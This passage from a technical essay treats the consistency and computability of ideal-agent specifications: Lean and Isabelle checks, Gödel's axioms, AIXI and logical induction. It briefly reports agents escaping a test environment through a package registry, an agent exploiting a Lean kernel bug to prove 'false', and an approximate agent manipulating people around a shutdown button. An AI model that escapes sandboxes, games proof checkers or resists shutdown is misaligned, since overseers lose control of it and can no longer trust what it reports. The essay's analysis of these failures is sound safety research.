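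The theorem requires this correspondence to have a closed graph. Suppose P₁, P₂, … approach P, and P(A) lies strictly between a and b. Then Pₙ(A) also lies strictly between them for all large enough n, so every P′ₙ assigned to such a Pₙ gives the statement probability 1, and so does the limit of the P′ₙ. This step would fail if the condition used ≤ instead of <, because Pₙ(A) could approach b from above without ever being at most b.

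The condition cannot be satisfied if < is replaced with ≤. The argument about H would still force P(H) to be 0.3, but with a = b = 0.3 the reasoner would have to be certain that P(H) was exactly 0.3. It would then be certain that H was false, so P(H) would be 0.

### What the weakened condition costs

*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that a reasoner of this kind gives probability 0 to the ordinary whole numbers. This is because of the sentence G: the reasoner is certain that 1 − P⌜G⌝ is greater than 0 but smaller than 1/10, 1/100 and every other ordinary positive fraction. No ordinary number fits that description, so every structure the reasoner considers possible contains numbers beyond the ordinary ones, like the timelines with extra steps in the first section. The result depends on countable additivity, the rule that probabilities can be added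 up over infinitely many separate cases. If the probabilities only have to add up over finitely many cases, they can be confined to the ordinary numbers and still satisfy a version of the condition.

The reasoner also can't accept a full description of itself. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that a coherent reasoner that meets the weakened condition must give probability 0 to the statement, in its own language, that its probabilities are coherent and meet a condition of this kind for every sentence. Researchers had hoped to start with a small positive probability for this statement and strengthen the reasoner's self-knowledge by repeatedly conditioning on it, but the result rules this out.

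Even a modest demand for exact self-knowledge can cause a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) adds to a minimal set of axioms the principle that a reasoner certain of A is also certain that it is certain of A. Take a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". If λ had probability 1, the principle would make the reasoner certain that λ has probability 1, and so certain that λ is false. So λ doesn't have probability 1, which makes λ true. But this argument proves λ in the theory, and the theory assigns probability 1 to whatever it proves, so λ must also have probability 1. The paper notes that the principle might still hold for every sentence in some model of the original axioms. The contradiction comes from making the principle an axiom, because the theory then also assigns probability 1 to the principle.

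The fixed-point proof doesn't supply an algorithm. Demski and colleagues suggest using these probabilities to improve their theorem about self-trust, but they say that the system isn't computationally feasible. Logical induction is a computable alternative with a larger margin of error. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves that logical inductors have accurate beliefs about their own current probabilities, up to errors that shrink towards zero the longer they run.

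### Finding the condition that works

"It trusts its successor's proofs" describes both an agent that can conclude a statement about κ and one that can conclude it only about κ − 1. "It knows its own probabilities" fits both the condition with < and the one with ≤. In each pair, one condition can be met and the other leads to a contradiction, but you can't tell which from the informal description. Intuition can also be too pessimistic, as it was for the people who expected two FairBots to defect.

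Attempting an existence proof shows where the condition has to be weakened, because the closed-graph step works for < but fails for ≤. Anyone who has already derived results from the stronger condition then has to check them again. For example, a designer might tell an agent to ask for help whenever its own probability for some claim is at least 0.3, assuming that the agent always knows its own probabilities. If the claim is H, the rule applies, but the agent is only 70% sure that it does, and further thought won't settle the question.

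## Checking consistency by machine

Software can do much of the work of finding out whether a list of conditions has a witness. A model finder searches for a structure in which all the conditions hold, and a prover searches for a derivation of a contradiction. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the conditions in a formal language, as statements about an unspecified relation, policy or set of beliefs.
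2. Run a model finder. If it returns a structure, read it, because it may be a degenerate witness.
3. Run a prover with "false" as the statement to prove.
4. If the prover succeeds, remove conditions until you have a minimal conflict, which is a contradictory set that becomes satisfiable when any one of its members goes.

A specification is consistent if a model finder finds a structure that satisfies it, and inconsistent if a theorem prover derives a contradiction from it. If both programs run out of time first, we still don't know whether it is consistent.

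### Every ranking of four runs

The example from the first section is small enough to search completely. Its five conditions are (1) a preference for S1 over S0, (2) a preference for L1 over L0, (3) no preference between short and long runs, (4) completeness and (5) transitivity.

A preference relation on four runs is a table of 16 yes-or-no entries, one for each ordered pair. If every run is at least as good as itself, 12 entries remain free, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 relations. Of these, 729 are complete, 355 are transitive and 75 are both. None of the 75 meets the other three conditions. Here is what happens when we leave out one condition at a time:

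| Conditions imposed | Relations that meet them |
|---|---|
| All five | 0 |
| All except 1 | 0 |
| All except 2 | 0 |
| All except 3 (no preference between lengths) | 13 |
| All except 4 (completeness) | 1 |
| All except 5 (transitivity) | 1 |

The hand derivation had already produced the partial ranking that survives without completeness. The search adds that it is the only one.

To find a minimal conflict, we leave out each condition in turn. If the rest still conflict, we discard that condition for good, and otherwise we put it back. If we start with condition 1, we discard it and find that the other four are all necessary, which leaves conditions 2, 3, 4 and 5. If we work backwards from condition 5, we end with 1, 3, 4 and 5.

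These are the example's only two minimal conflicts. A repair has to break both, so the designer must give up condition 3, 4 or 5, or else both 1 and 2. A designer who stopped after finding one minimal conflict might drop only condition 2, and the list would still be unsatisfiable.

### The same check in Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step of a proof. In the code below, `R x y` means that the agent likes x at least as much as y.

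```lean
inductive Run where
  | S0 | S1 | L0 | L1
open Run

structure Spec (R : Run → Run → Prop) : Prop where
  short : R S1 S0 ∧ ¬ R S0 S1
  long  : R L1 L0 ∧ ¬ R L0 L1
  cross : (R S0 L0 ↔ R L0 S0) ∧ (R S0 L1 ↔ R L1 S0) ∧
          (R S1 L0 ↔ R L0 S1) ∧ (R S1 L1 ↔ R L1 S1)
  trans : ∀ x y z, R x y → R y z → R x z

def gap (x y : Run) : Prop :=
  x = y ∨ (x = S1 ∧ y = S0) ∨ (x = L1 ∧ y = L0)

theorem satisfiable : ∃ R, Spec R := by
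  refine ⟨gap, ⟨by simp [gap], by simp [gap], by simp [gap], ?_⟩⟩
  intro x y z
  cases x <;> cases y <;> cases z <;> simp [gap]

theorem conflict (R : Run → Run → Prop) (h : Spec R)
    (complete : ∀ x y, R x y ∨ R y x) : False := by
  have a : R S0 L0 := (complete S0 L0).elim id h.cross.1.mpr
  have b : R L0 S1 := (complete L0 S1).elim id h.cross.2.2.1.mp
  exact h.short.2 (h.trans _ _ _ a b)
```

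`Spec` lists every condition except completeness. The line marked `cross` expresses the lack of preference between lengths: for each short run and each long one, the agent either is indifferent between them or doesn't rank them. `gap` defines the partial ranking, and `satisfiable` uses it to prove that some relation meets the specification. `conflict` adds completeness and derives a contradiction. Its proof never uses `h.long`, which suggests that condition 2 isn't needed for the conflict.

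The important line is `∃ R, Spec R`. Lean lets people define a structure that nothing satisfies, and will then check any number of theorems about things with that structure. If we moved completeness into `Spec`, the definition would still compile, and we would discover the problem only when we tried to prove `satisfiable`.

A designer can also write conditions into Lean with the keyword `axiom`, which makes Lean accept them without proof. This is riskier because, if the axioms contradict each other, every statement becomes provable.

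### Gödel's axioms for a God-like being

One of the best-known contradictions found by software comes from a description of an ideal being. Around 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote out a formal argument for the existence of God. It treats "positive" as a basic notion that applies to properties. One property entails another if, necessarily, everything that has the first has the second. The argument includes these definitions and axioms:

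- A being is God-like if it has every positive property.
- Exactly one of a property and its negation is positive.
- Whatever a positive property entails is also positive.
- A property is an essence of a being if it entails every property that the being has.
- A being has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there is necessarily something with that essence.
- Necessary existence is positive.

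The fault is in the definition of essence. Nothing can have the property of not being identical to itself, so that property vacuously entails every property and is an essence of every being. A being can therefore have necessary existence only if something is not identical to itself. This is impossible, so nothing can have necessary existence, and necessary existence also entails every property. Necessary existence is positive, so every property it entails is positive. But the axioms allow only one of each pair of opposite properties to be positive.

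Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, report that nobody noticed the contradiction from the early 1970s, when the manuscript appeared, until 2013, when the prover Leo-II detected it automatically. The argument was popular throughout that period. Leo-II found the empty property by trying substitutions, which Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019), in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, describe as blind guessing. People then needed considerable time to understand the proof and had to reconstruct it in the proof assistant Isabelle.

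Most work on the argument had used a version by the logician Dana Scott. While transcribing Gödel's notes, Scott added to the definition of essence the requirement that a being have its own essences. The empty property is then no longer an essence of anything, because nothing has it. According to *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer* (2020), Scott had removed the inconsistency without knowing it was there. In the mailing-list message *Odifreddi*, Chow (2022) credits the software's developers with discovering the inconsistency, but adds that people already knew Gödel's literal argument had a problem and how to repair it.

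The Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory GoedelVariantHOML1poss* applies the procedure to a variant of Gödel's axioms. The model finder Nitpick searches for a model of the axioms and reports "unknown". A prover then derives a contradiction from three of the axioms, together with the definition of necessary existence and the fact about the empty property. The written proof takes six steps. Nitpick's failure to find a model only hinted that the axioms were inconsistent, and the derivation proved it.

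Nitpick does find a model for Scott's version, as recorded in the code in *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022). One can also build a model by hand with a single possible world and a single being, g, by counting a property as positive exactly when g has it.

- g either has a property or lacks it, so exactly one of each pair of opposites is positive.
- If g has a property, it has everything that property entails.
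- g has every positive property, so it is God-like, and being God-like is positive, as Scott's axioms also require.
- Every essence of g is a property that g has, so something has it. g therefore has necessary existence, which makes necessary existence positive.

With Gödel's definition, the same structure fails at the last step because the empty property becomes an essence of g. Nothing has that property, so g no longer has necessary existence.

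This model has only one world, so everything true in it is necessarily true. The same holds in every model of Scott's axioms, as the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had observed, and Kirchner and colleagues report that provers quickly confirmed this. The axioms are consistent, but they imply that nothing could have been otherwise. Nitpick confirmed that this result doesn't follow from the later versions of the axioms by C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting.

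### Which assumptions a contradiction uses

Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, translated thirty Isabelle files on the argument into Lean and recorded which assumptions each proof used. Deriving the contradiction in Gödel's axioms requires the ones about opposites, entailment and necessary existence, and the assumption that at least one possible world exists. Each axiom is a claim about every world, so if there are no worlds, they all hold vacuously. A consistency check that allowed this empty structure would have passed Gödel's axioms.

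The assumptions that a prover lists depend on the proof. An early Lean version of the contradiction also assumed that at least one individual exists, but only because an automatic simplification step relied on it. Benzmüller found a proof without that assumption. So the listed assumptions conflict, but some may be unnecessary, and somebody still has to check whether any can be removed.

Lean's core has no model finder, so Benzmüller could only record Nitpick's results as comments. Lean can still check a finite structure that another program has found, by evaluating each condition on it.

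### A utility theorem that covers only indifferent agents

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used Lean to prove the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, under which an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms maximises expected utility. The axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and a continuity axiom that plays the role of the Archimedean property. Li states continuity like this. Suppose p ≽ q, q ≽ r and p ≻ r. Then there are numbers α and β strictly between 0 and 1 for which

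αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.

The axiom allows q to be the same lottery as p, and this causes a contradiction. Let p and q both be certain gold, let r be certain nothing, and suppose the agent prefers gold. The axiom requires some mixture of gold and nothing to be better than certain gold. But independence implies that certain gold is better than any such mixture. The same argument works for any two lotteries that the agent doesn't consider equally good. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can meet Li's axioms.

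The theorem is still true of that agent, whose utility function gives every outcome the same number, but it doesn't cover the agents that the original theorem is about. Requiring p ≻ q and q ≻ r would repair the continuity axiom. Li writes that preferences based on a utility function satisfy all the axioms, but the supporting code proves only independence. Trying to prove continuity for an agent that prefers gold to nothing would have revealed the mistake.

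Li then builds on these axioms to define "aligned" AI preferences, adding conditions about deferring to people and avoiding catastrophe, but gives no example of an agent that satisfies the definition. Such agents do exist, but because the definition includes the utility axioms, all of them are indifferent between everything, including catastrophes.

Repairing continuity would admit more agents, but the two added conditions have problems of their own.

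- **Avoiding catastrophe.** If a lottery has any chance of a catastrophic outcome, the AI must like some lottery at least as much. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so this condition excludes nothing.
- **Deferring to people.** Li's explanation is that the AI should prefer p to q if people prefer p to everything to which they prefer q. The code has p and q the wrong way round in the "if" part. When people's preferences are complete and transitive, the AI must like whatever people consider worse at least as much as what they consider better.

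Another part of the code is inconsistent outright. Li assumes as an axiom that a reward model has complete and transitive preferences if it fits a non-empty set of comparisons with no direct contradictions. But in the code, the model's preferences are a separate component from its utility function, and a user can replace the default formula that links them. A model that ranks p over q and nothing else therefore fits a data set containing only that comparison, but its preferences aren't complete. This makes the axiom false, so anyone who uses it can prove every statement in Lean. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so a reader can check whether a result uses this one.

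Lean correctly checked that the conclusions followed from the definitions, but no proof checker can verify that a definition of "aligned" describes an aligned AI.

### A proof assistant that trusts its own proofs

In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used another proof assistant, HOL4, to formalise part of the problem of self-trust. They wanted HOL4 to be able to infer φ from "φ has a proof". Löb's theorem implies that HOL4 can't justify that step in general from its own axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed that there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that ordinary set theory can't prove it exists.

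The assumption makes it possible to build a model of HOL's logic inside HOL, in which every statement with a proof is true. For each statement φ, the program also proves that φ means the same inside the model as outside, so if φ has a proof, φ is true. An infinite series of such assumptions extends the method to systems that replace themselves with successors, much as the symbol κ did for the agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*.

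The consistency proof depends entirely on the model's existence, which rests on an assumption that HOL can't check. This is common for strong theories. A machine can verify that a structure satisfies the axioms, but proving that the structure exists may require stronger axioms than the ones being tested.

### When neither search gives an answer

Most model finders try finite structures, starting with the smallest, but some consistent specifications have no finite model. For example, a specification might say that an agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it never prefers a run to itself, and that for every run there is a better one. An infinite series of runs worth 1, 2, 3 and so on meets these conditions, but no finite set of runs does, because repeatedly moving to a better run would eventually lead back to an earlier one, and transitivity would make that run better than itself.

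If a specification is consistent but only infinite structures satisfy it, a model finder that tries one finite size after another will search forever. So will a prover, because there is no contradiction to find. A person has to propose an infinite structure and prove that it satisfies the specification. This is true of most axioms about lotteries, because even two prizes give infinitely many lotteries.

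Provers also miss some contradictions and fail to prove some theorems that have known proofs. Benzmüller turned the Isabelle files into a test set of 294 theorems, all with known proofs, and ran six provers on it. With 60 seconds for each theorem, the provers together proved 232, or about four-fifths. Switching one prover, Zipperposition, from a single mode to the combination of modes its developers recommend raised its total from 101 to 213. A report that a prover "found no contradiction" therefore means little unless it also states the time limit and settings.

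Better search doesn't remove this limit. Kang and Kim (2026) show in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that any program that checks candidate proofs and gives up after a limited number of attempts will wrongly give up on infinitely many provable statements, whether the candidates come from a fixed list or from an AI trained on every proof ever written. A failed search looks the same whether there is no proof or the program hasn't reached it yet. Finding a contradiction or a finite model settles whether a list of conditions is consistent, but a long search that finds no contradiction is only weak evidence of consistency.

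### Errors in the checker

A proof checker is a program and can have bugs. Kang and Kim report that Lean 4.32.1 fixed an error in the kernel found with the help of an OpenAI model. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more problems, which OpenAI had reported after using AI to attack the system. An OpenAI agent had used one of them to construct two different proofs of "false".

A bug like that could make Lean accept a proof that an agent exists when none does, or that a consistent list of conditions is contradictory. Kang and Kim list three defences: recheck the proof with an independent program, prove the kernel correct in another theory, or keep the kernel small enough for people to inspect.

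This risk is smaller when the witness is small. The relation `gap` has two comparisons besides each run's comparison with itself, so anyone can check the conditions on paper. The risk is greater when the existence proof is long, or when an AI wrote it and had a reason to get it past the checker.

Even a correct checker doesn't establish that the formal setting matches the system people run. Kang and Kim illustrate this with an incident in July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment through its package registry. The environment's tests had treated the registry as a way to download packages, but it could also be made to send requests to other servers. A proof that agents couldn't escape from the environment as modelled would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

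### The falling cost of formal proof

The labour of formalising a theory was long the main reason not to do it, but AI has quickly changed that. Benzmüller wrote the Lean proofs with Anthropic's Claude, including proofs of five statements left unproved in the Isabelle files. Lean's core lacks the strong automation that Isabelle users rely on, so the proofs had to be spelled out and grew from 212 lines to 497. Benzmüller didn't have to trust Claude to get them right, because Lean's kernel checked each one.

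AI now also produces many formal proofs. Kang and Kim report that in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts from a model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs.

The list of conditions for an ideal agent is usually far shorter than any of this, so once the conditions are precise, the work of proving that a witness exists is no longer much of an obstacle. Making them precise still takes human judgement. OpenAI's catalogue of formal proofs lists its review status as "unchecked", so people still had to confirm that the Lean statements matched the intended mathematics.

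Benzmüller could automate most of that comparison because a formal original already existed in Isabelle. A program parsed 548 statements in both languages and found each pair identical, and further checks confirmed that it had parsed the formulas correctly. The 2015 conditions for shutdown have no formal original, so somebody has to decide what "no incentive" and "otherwise" mean before a machine can check them.

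A designer can catch some mistakes at this stage by writing down one agent that the specification should accept and several that it should reject, then having Lean check them all. Testing an agent that prefers gold to nothing would have exposed the error in Li's continuity axiom, and testing one that ranks a catastrophe above everything else would have shown that the safety condition excludes nothing.

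## From an ideal agent to one that can be computed

Some existence proofs describe an agent that no program can implement. AIXI, the best-known ideal agent in AI research, is uncomputable, and so are agents with reflective oracles. A result about such an agent can inform work on real systems only if some program approximates the agent and the result still holds for that program.

### Four levels of computability

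Wyeth and colleagues use four levels to describe how well a program can determine the values of a function f:

| Level | What some program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Outputs f(x) exactly | Whether x is prime |
| Estimable | Outputs a number as close to f(x) as you ask | The square root of x |
| Lower semicomputable | Makes guesses that never fall and approach f(x) | 1 if program x ever stops, otherwise 0 |
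| Limit-computable | Makes guesses that approach f(x) | 1 if exactly one of two programs ever stops, otherwise 0 |

In the third example, the program outputs 0 and switches to 1 if x stops. In the fourth, it may have to switch from 0 to 1 and back. The output is eventually right in both cases, but nobody can tell in general whether the current output is final. With a square root, by contrast, the program can calculate how large its error can be.

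Some functions are outside all four levels. One example is the function that determines whether program x stops on every possible input. No program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer for every x.

### AIXI term by term

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an agent that can learn to act in any environment a program could simulate. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give a formula for its action at step t. With w standing for the innermost sum, it is:

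aₜ = arg max over aₜ of Σ over oₜrₜ … max over aₜ₊ₘ of Σ over oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ of [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] · w

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ

- **Programs.** Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment. When the universal computer U runs q on a list of actions, it outputs observations o and rewards r. Only programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far contribute to w.
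- **Weights.** ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.
- **Rewards.** The bracket adds up the rewards from now until m steps ahead.
- **Sums and maxima.** The sums average over what the environment might do. The maxima assume that the agent will choose the best action at every later step.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12, so the shorter has four times the weight. The shorter predicts a reward of 1 for action A and 0 for action B. The longer predicts 0 for A and 3 for B. AIXI compares 4 × 1 with 1 × 3 and chooses A. If the longer program predicted 5 for B, AIXI would choose B.

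Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can compute AIXI's choices. If a program could, someone could write an environment that runs it, gives reward 0 while the agent does what the program outputs, and gives reward 1 at every step after the agent first does something else. AIXI gives this environment some positive weight, say one in a million. If AIXI always does what the program outputs, it sees only zeros, and the value it expects from carrying on eventually falls below one in a million. But every reward so far has matched this environment, so its weight hasn't fallen, and doing something else is worth at least one in a million. AIXI would therefore do something else, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its choices.

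### How far beyond computable

Leike and Hutter also work out how uncomputable AIXI is. The table gives upper bounds:

| Agent | Exactly the best action | Within ε of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which never ends | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |
| AIXI with an infinite future, original definition | Limit-computable with a stronger oracle | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |
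| AIXI with an infinite future, revised definition | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable |

An exactly optimal action is harder to compute because two actions may be equally good. Either would do, but a program that compares increasingly accurate estimates of their values can never confirm the tie. Choosing an action whose value is within ε of the best avoids this problem.

Another problem with the original definition is that it counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues without further rewards. The original AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts all the rewards an agent receives, so the agent chooses the first. The revision also makes the near-optimal agent limit-computable, but for some choices of U even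 that agent isn't computable.

Leike and Hutter think an ideal must be limit-computable to guide practical research. That requirement is too strict for an ideal used only as inspiration, since Veness and colleagues had already designed a working agent from AIXI's formula. But it makes sense for anyone who wants a program to approach the ideal's behaviour.

AIXI can also pursue goals other than a sum of rewards, though a best policy may then not exist. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proves that one exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference. Suppose instead that an agent gets 1 − 1/n for pressing a button at step n and 0 for never pressing it. No policy is best, because the agent can always do better by pressing one step later but gets 0 if it waits forever. Reasoning about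 what the optimal agent would do here repeats the mistake in Perron's paradox of assuming that there is one.

### What the approximations give up

Hutter's own approximation, AIXItl, considers only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps to choose each action. Each program proposes an action and estimates how much reward it will earn. AIXItl admits a program only if it finds a proof, of limited length, that the program never overestimates. It then takes the action proposed by the admitted program with the highest estimate. AIXItl is therefore claimed to be best only among programs within these limits whose estimates it can verify, rather than among all agents.

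AIXItl is computable, but it needs too much computation to be practical. Choosing one action can take about t × 2ˡ steps. When l is 100 bits, enough for about a dozen characters of text, 2ˡ is more than 10³⁰. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that existing approximations of AIXI are still impractical. It adds that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power to make steady gains on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments.

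Veness and colleagues built the first approximation that could run on ordinary computers, and it replaces both halves of the formula. To plan six steps ahead by comparing every future exactly, an agent with four actions and ten possible percepts would have to examine 40⁶, or about 4 billion, sequences. Their agent instead samples possible futures and takes more samples for the actions that look promising.

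For learning, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) replaces the set of all programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of experience from at most the last D bits. There are more than 200 billion such trees when D is 6, but a method called context tree weighting averages over all of them. At each branch, it gives half the weight to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back. The time to process each new experience grows only in proportion to D. The agent can't learn a pattern that depends on anything earlier than the last D bits.

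Veness and colleagues tested their agent on small games and mazes, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. They called the results encouraging. The results showed that AIXI's formula could lead to a working design, but not that the design would scale to harder environments.

### An ideal of learning that seemed unattainable

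Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether an agent that starts out ignorant can eventually do as well as one that knows its environment. Let V be the value of the agent's policy from now on, and V* the highest value possible from the same point, both between 0 and 1. They defined two standards:

- **Strong asymptotic optimality.** V* − V approaches 0 in every computable environment.
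- **Weak asymptotic optimality.** The average of V* − V over all steps so far approaches 0 in every computable environment.

An agent that meets the weak standard can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare. Lattimore and Hutter reported that no agent could meet the strong standard.

Suppose each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous one's. In one environment, playing "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and playing "down" gives none. Whenever the agent is about to play down three times in a row, its value is at most 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36. A strongly optimal agent's value must approach 0.5, so after some step T it never plays three downs in a row again. A second environment differs only after T, when the third consecutive down, and every down after that, gives a reward of 1. The agent receives the same rewards as before, so it behaves the same way and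 never discovers the difference. Its value stays at or below 0.5, while always playing down is worth 0.9² = 0.81.

This proof assumes that the agent's history determines its action. An agent that randomises has no fixed T around which to build the second environment. Suppose it plays down at step t with probability 1/∛t, independently of its other choices. That probability shrinks towards 0, and so does the loss from exploring. But the probability of three downs in a row starting at step t is about 1/t, and these probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent is certain to play three downs in a row infinitely often.

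*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, Inq, that uses randomisation to meet the strong standard in every computable environment, including random ones. Inq considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to follow the ones it expects to learn more from. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and its exploration tends towards zero. The proof requires that the agent not become more and more far-sighted. Inq isn't computable, because it starts by considering every computable environment.

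Lattimore and Hutter's other negative results also concern deterministic agents. No computable deterministic agent meets even the weak standard, because an environment can run the agent's program and give a reward of 1 for every action except the one the program chooses. They also give a case in which even uncomputable deterministic agents fail when their planning horizon grows in proportion to their age. With ordinary discounting, they found an agent that meets the weak standard. It usually acts as if it were in the first environment on its list that fits its history, but it also explores at random in bursts that become rarer and longer. That agent is uncomputable too, though Lattimore and Hutter note that a program with a source of random numbers could run it if the list contained only simpler environments, such as those with finitely many states. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability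 of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) later described a limit-computable agent that meets the weak standard.

AIXI is deterministic, so it fails the strong standard. Laurent Orseau proved that it also fails the weak one, contrary to Hutter's conjecture, by showing that it eventually stops exploring.

An agent can also meet both standards after ruining its own prospects. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that once an agent falls into a trap, even the best policy available from there does just as badly. An agent that destroys its only source of reward on the first day therefore counts as optimal from the second day on. This matters in practice because an agent that keeps trying unfamiliar sequences of actions is likely to find whatever traps there are. A designer who wants a safe learner has to add a condition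 on what it may lose while learning.

More recent work shows that another kind of agent can also come close to the strong standard. AIXI and Inq learn a model of the environment and plan with it, whereas most practical reinforcement learning estimates the value of actions directly. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, the first agent that estimates these values directly and provably gets within any chosen ε of optimal in the long run. AIQI predicts how much reward will follow each action over the next H steps and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it explores at random at a small, fixed rate.

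An action's total reward isn't known until H steps later, so AIQI uses several predictors in rotation. Each one predicts only every Nth total, with N at least H, so that all the totals it predicted earlier are known before it predicts again. The proof assumes that the predictors give positive weight to the truth about AIQI's own behavior, and Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to meet that condition. The same methods let them prove that Self-AIXI comes within ε of optimal without the assumption about untaken actions that Catt and colleagues needed.

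### Logical induction, an ideal with an algorithm

Researchers also had a long list of desired properties for probabilities of unproved mathematical statements, but no agent that met them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) collects many that go back decades. One is that a program should be able to compute the probabilities, which rules out a 2013 proposal that has no computable approximation. The paper replaces much of the list with one condition and gives an algorithm that meets it.

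"Logical Induction" treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, traders see the prices and buy or sell shares, while a separate process gradually proves theorems. A trader's possible gains and losses are calculated under every assignment of truth values that the proofs so far leave open. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit.

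For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, the proof arrives on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader has risked at most $5 by then, and afterwards gains 50 cents a day without limit. A logical inductor must therefore raise the price. Its prices must also converge, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high.

The algorithm, called LIA, works like this:

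1. List all polynomial-time traders.
2. Scale down each trader's orders so that it can never lose more than a fixed budget.
3. Combine the traders into one trading firm, giving smaller weights to traders and budgets further down the list. If any single trader could exploit the market, so could the firm.
4. On day n, find prices at which the firm's orders can't gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

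The firm's total gains stay below 1 dollar (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), so neither the firm nor any trader can exploit the market.

Suitable prices for step 4 exist, even though the orders depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a rule that adds the number of shares the firm wants to buy to each price, subtracts the number it wants to sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. They require orders to change continuously with prices, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, where the rule leaves every price unchanged. If the firm wants to buy 3 × (0.6 − x) shares at price x, the fixed point is 0.6, where it doesn't trade. If it wants to buy one share at any price, the fixed point is 1. At a fixed point the firm buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it can't gain.

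LIA doesn't need the exact fixed point because, by continuity, some list of fractions close to it keeps the firm's gain below 2⁻ⁿ. LIA tries one list after another until it finds one that keeps the gain below this bound. It can check each list in finite time because the firm trades in only finitely many sentences on any day.

This search makes LIA impractical. If the firm trades in 20 sentences and LIA tries prices in whole cents, there are more than 10⁴⁰ lists of prices, and LIA may have to check each one against about a million combinations of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and leave efficiency as an open problem.

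Even with a faster search, no program could compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1 (above 99 cents, for example). Such a program would let us determine whether any sentence φ is a theorem. We would search for a proof of φ and, at the same time, for a price that falls outside a margin after the day computed for it. If φ isn't a theorem, its price settles below $1, so one of the two searches must succeed. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems. Although each day's prices are computable, the probabilities they approach are therefore only limit-computable.

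If a program can quickly write down a series of theorems, a logical inductor eventually gives the nth one a high probability by day n, even if proving it takes far longer. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using this in games between programs that read each other's code. FairBot only checks whether it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate, whereas a program with a logical inductor could adjust its confidence as proofs are found.

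Logical inductors assign probabilities but don't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) extends a similar idea to decisions. The agent must test, infinitely often, every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn high rewards, and follow those whose predictions of high reward prove correct.

### Which properties carry over

An agent can achieve near-optimal value even if its estimates are slightly wrong. Suppose its estimate of each action's value is off by at most δ. The action it chooses is then at most 2δ worse than the best one. If rewards count 0.9 times as much at each later step, the losses add up to at most 2δ/(1 − 0.9) = 20δ, so accurate enough estimates make the total loss as small as the designer likes.

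An agent that can only approximate the values of its actions can't be guaranteed to choose the best one, because an arbitrarily small error can reverse the order of two actions whose values are very close. Such errors can also break guarantees that depend on a tie. Armstrong's correction term, for example, makes an agent with exact estimates indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. In the earlier example, normal work scored 10 and each manipulation scored 9, so the agent still works normally if every estimate is off by as much as 0.4. But if manipulation didn't lower the score, both would score 10. An agent that rated normal work at 9.99 and manipulation at 10.01 would then manipulate people, even though the ideal agent had no incentive to.

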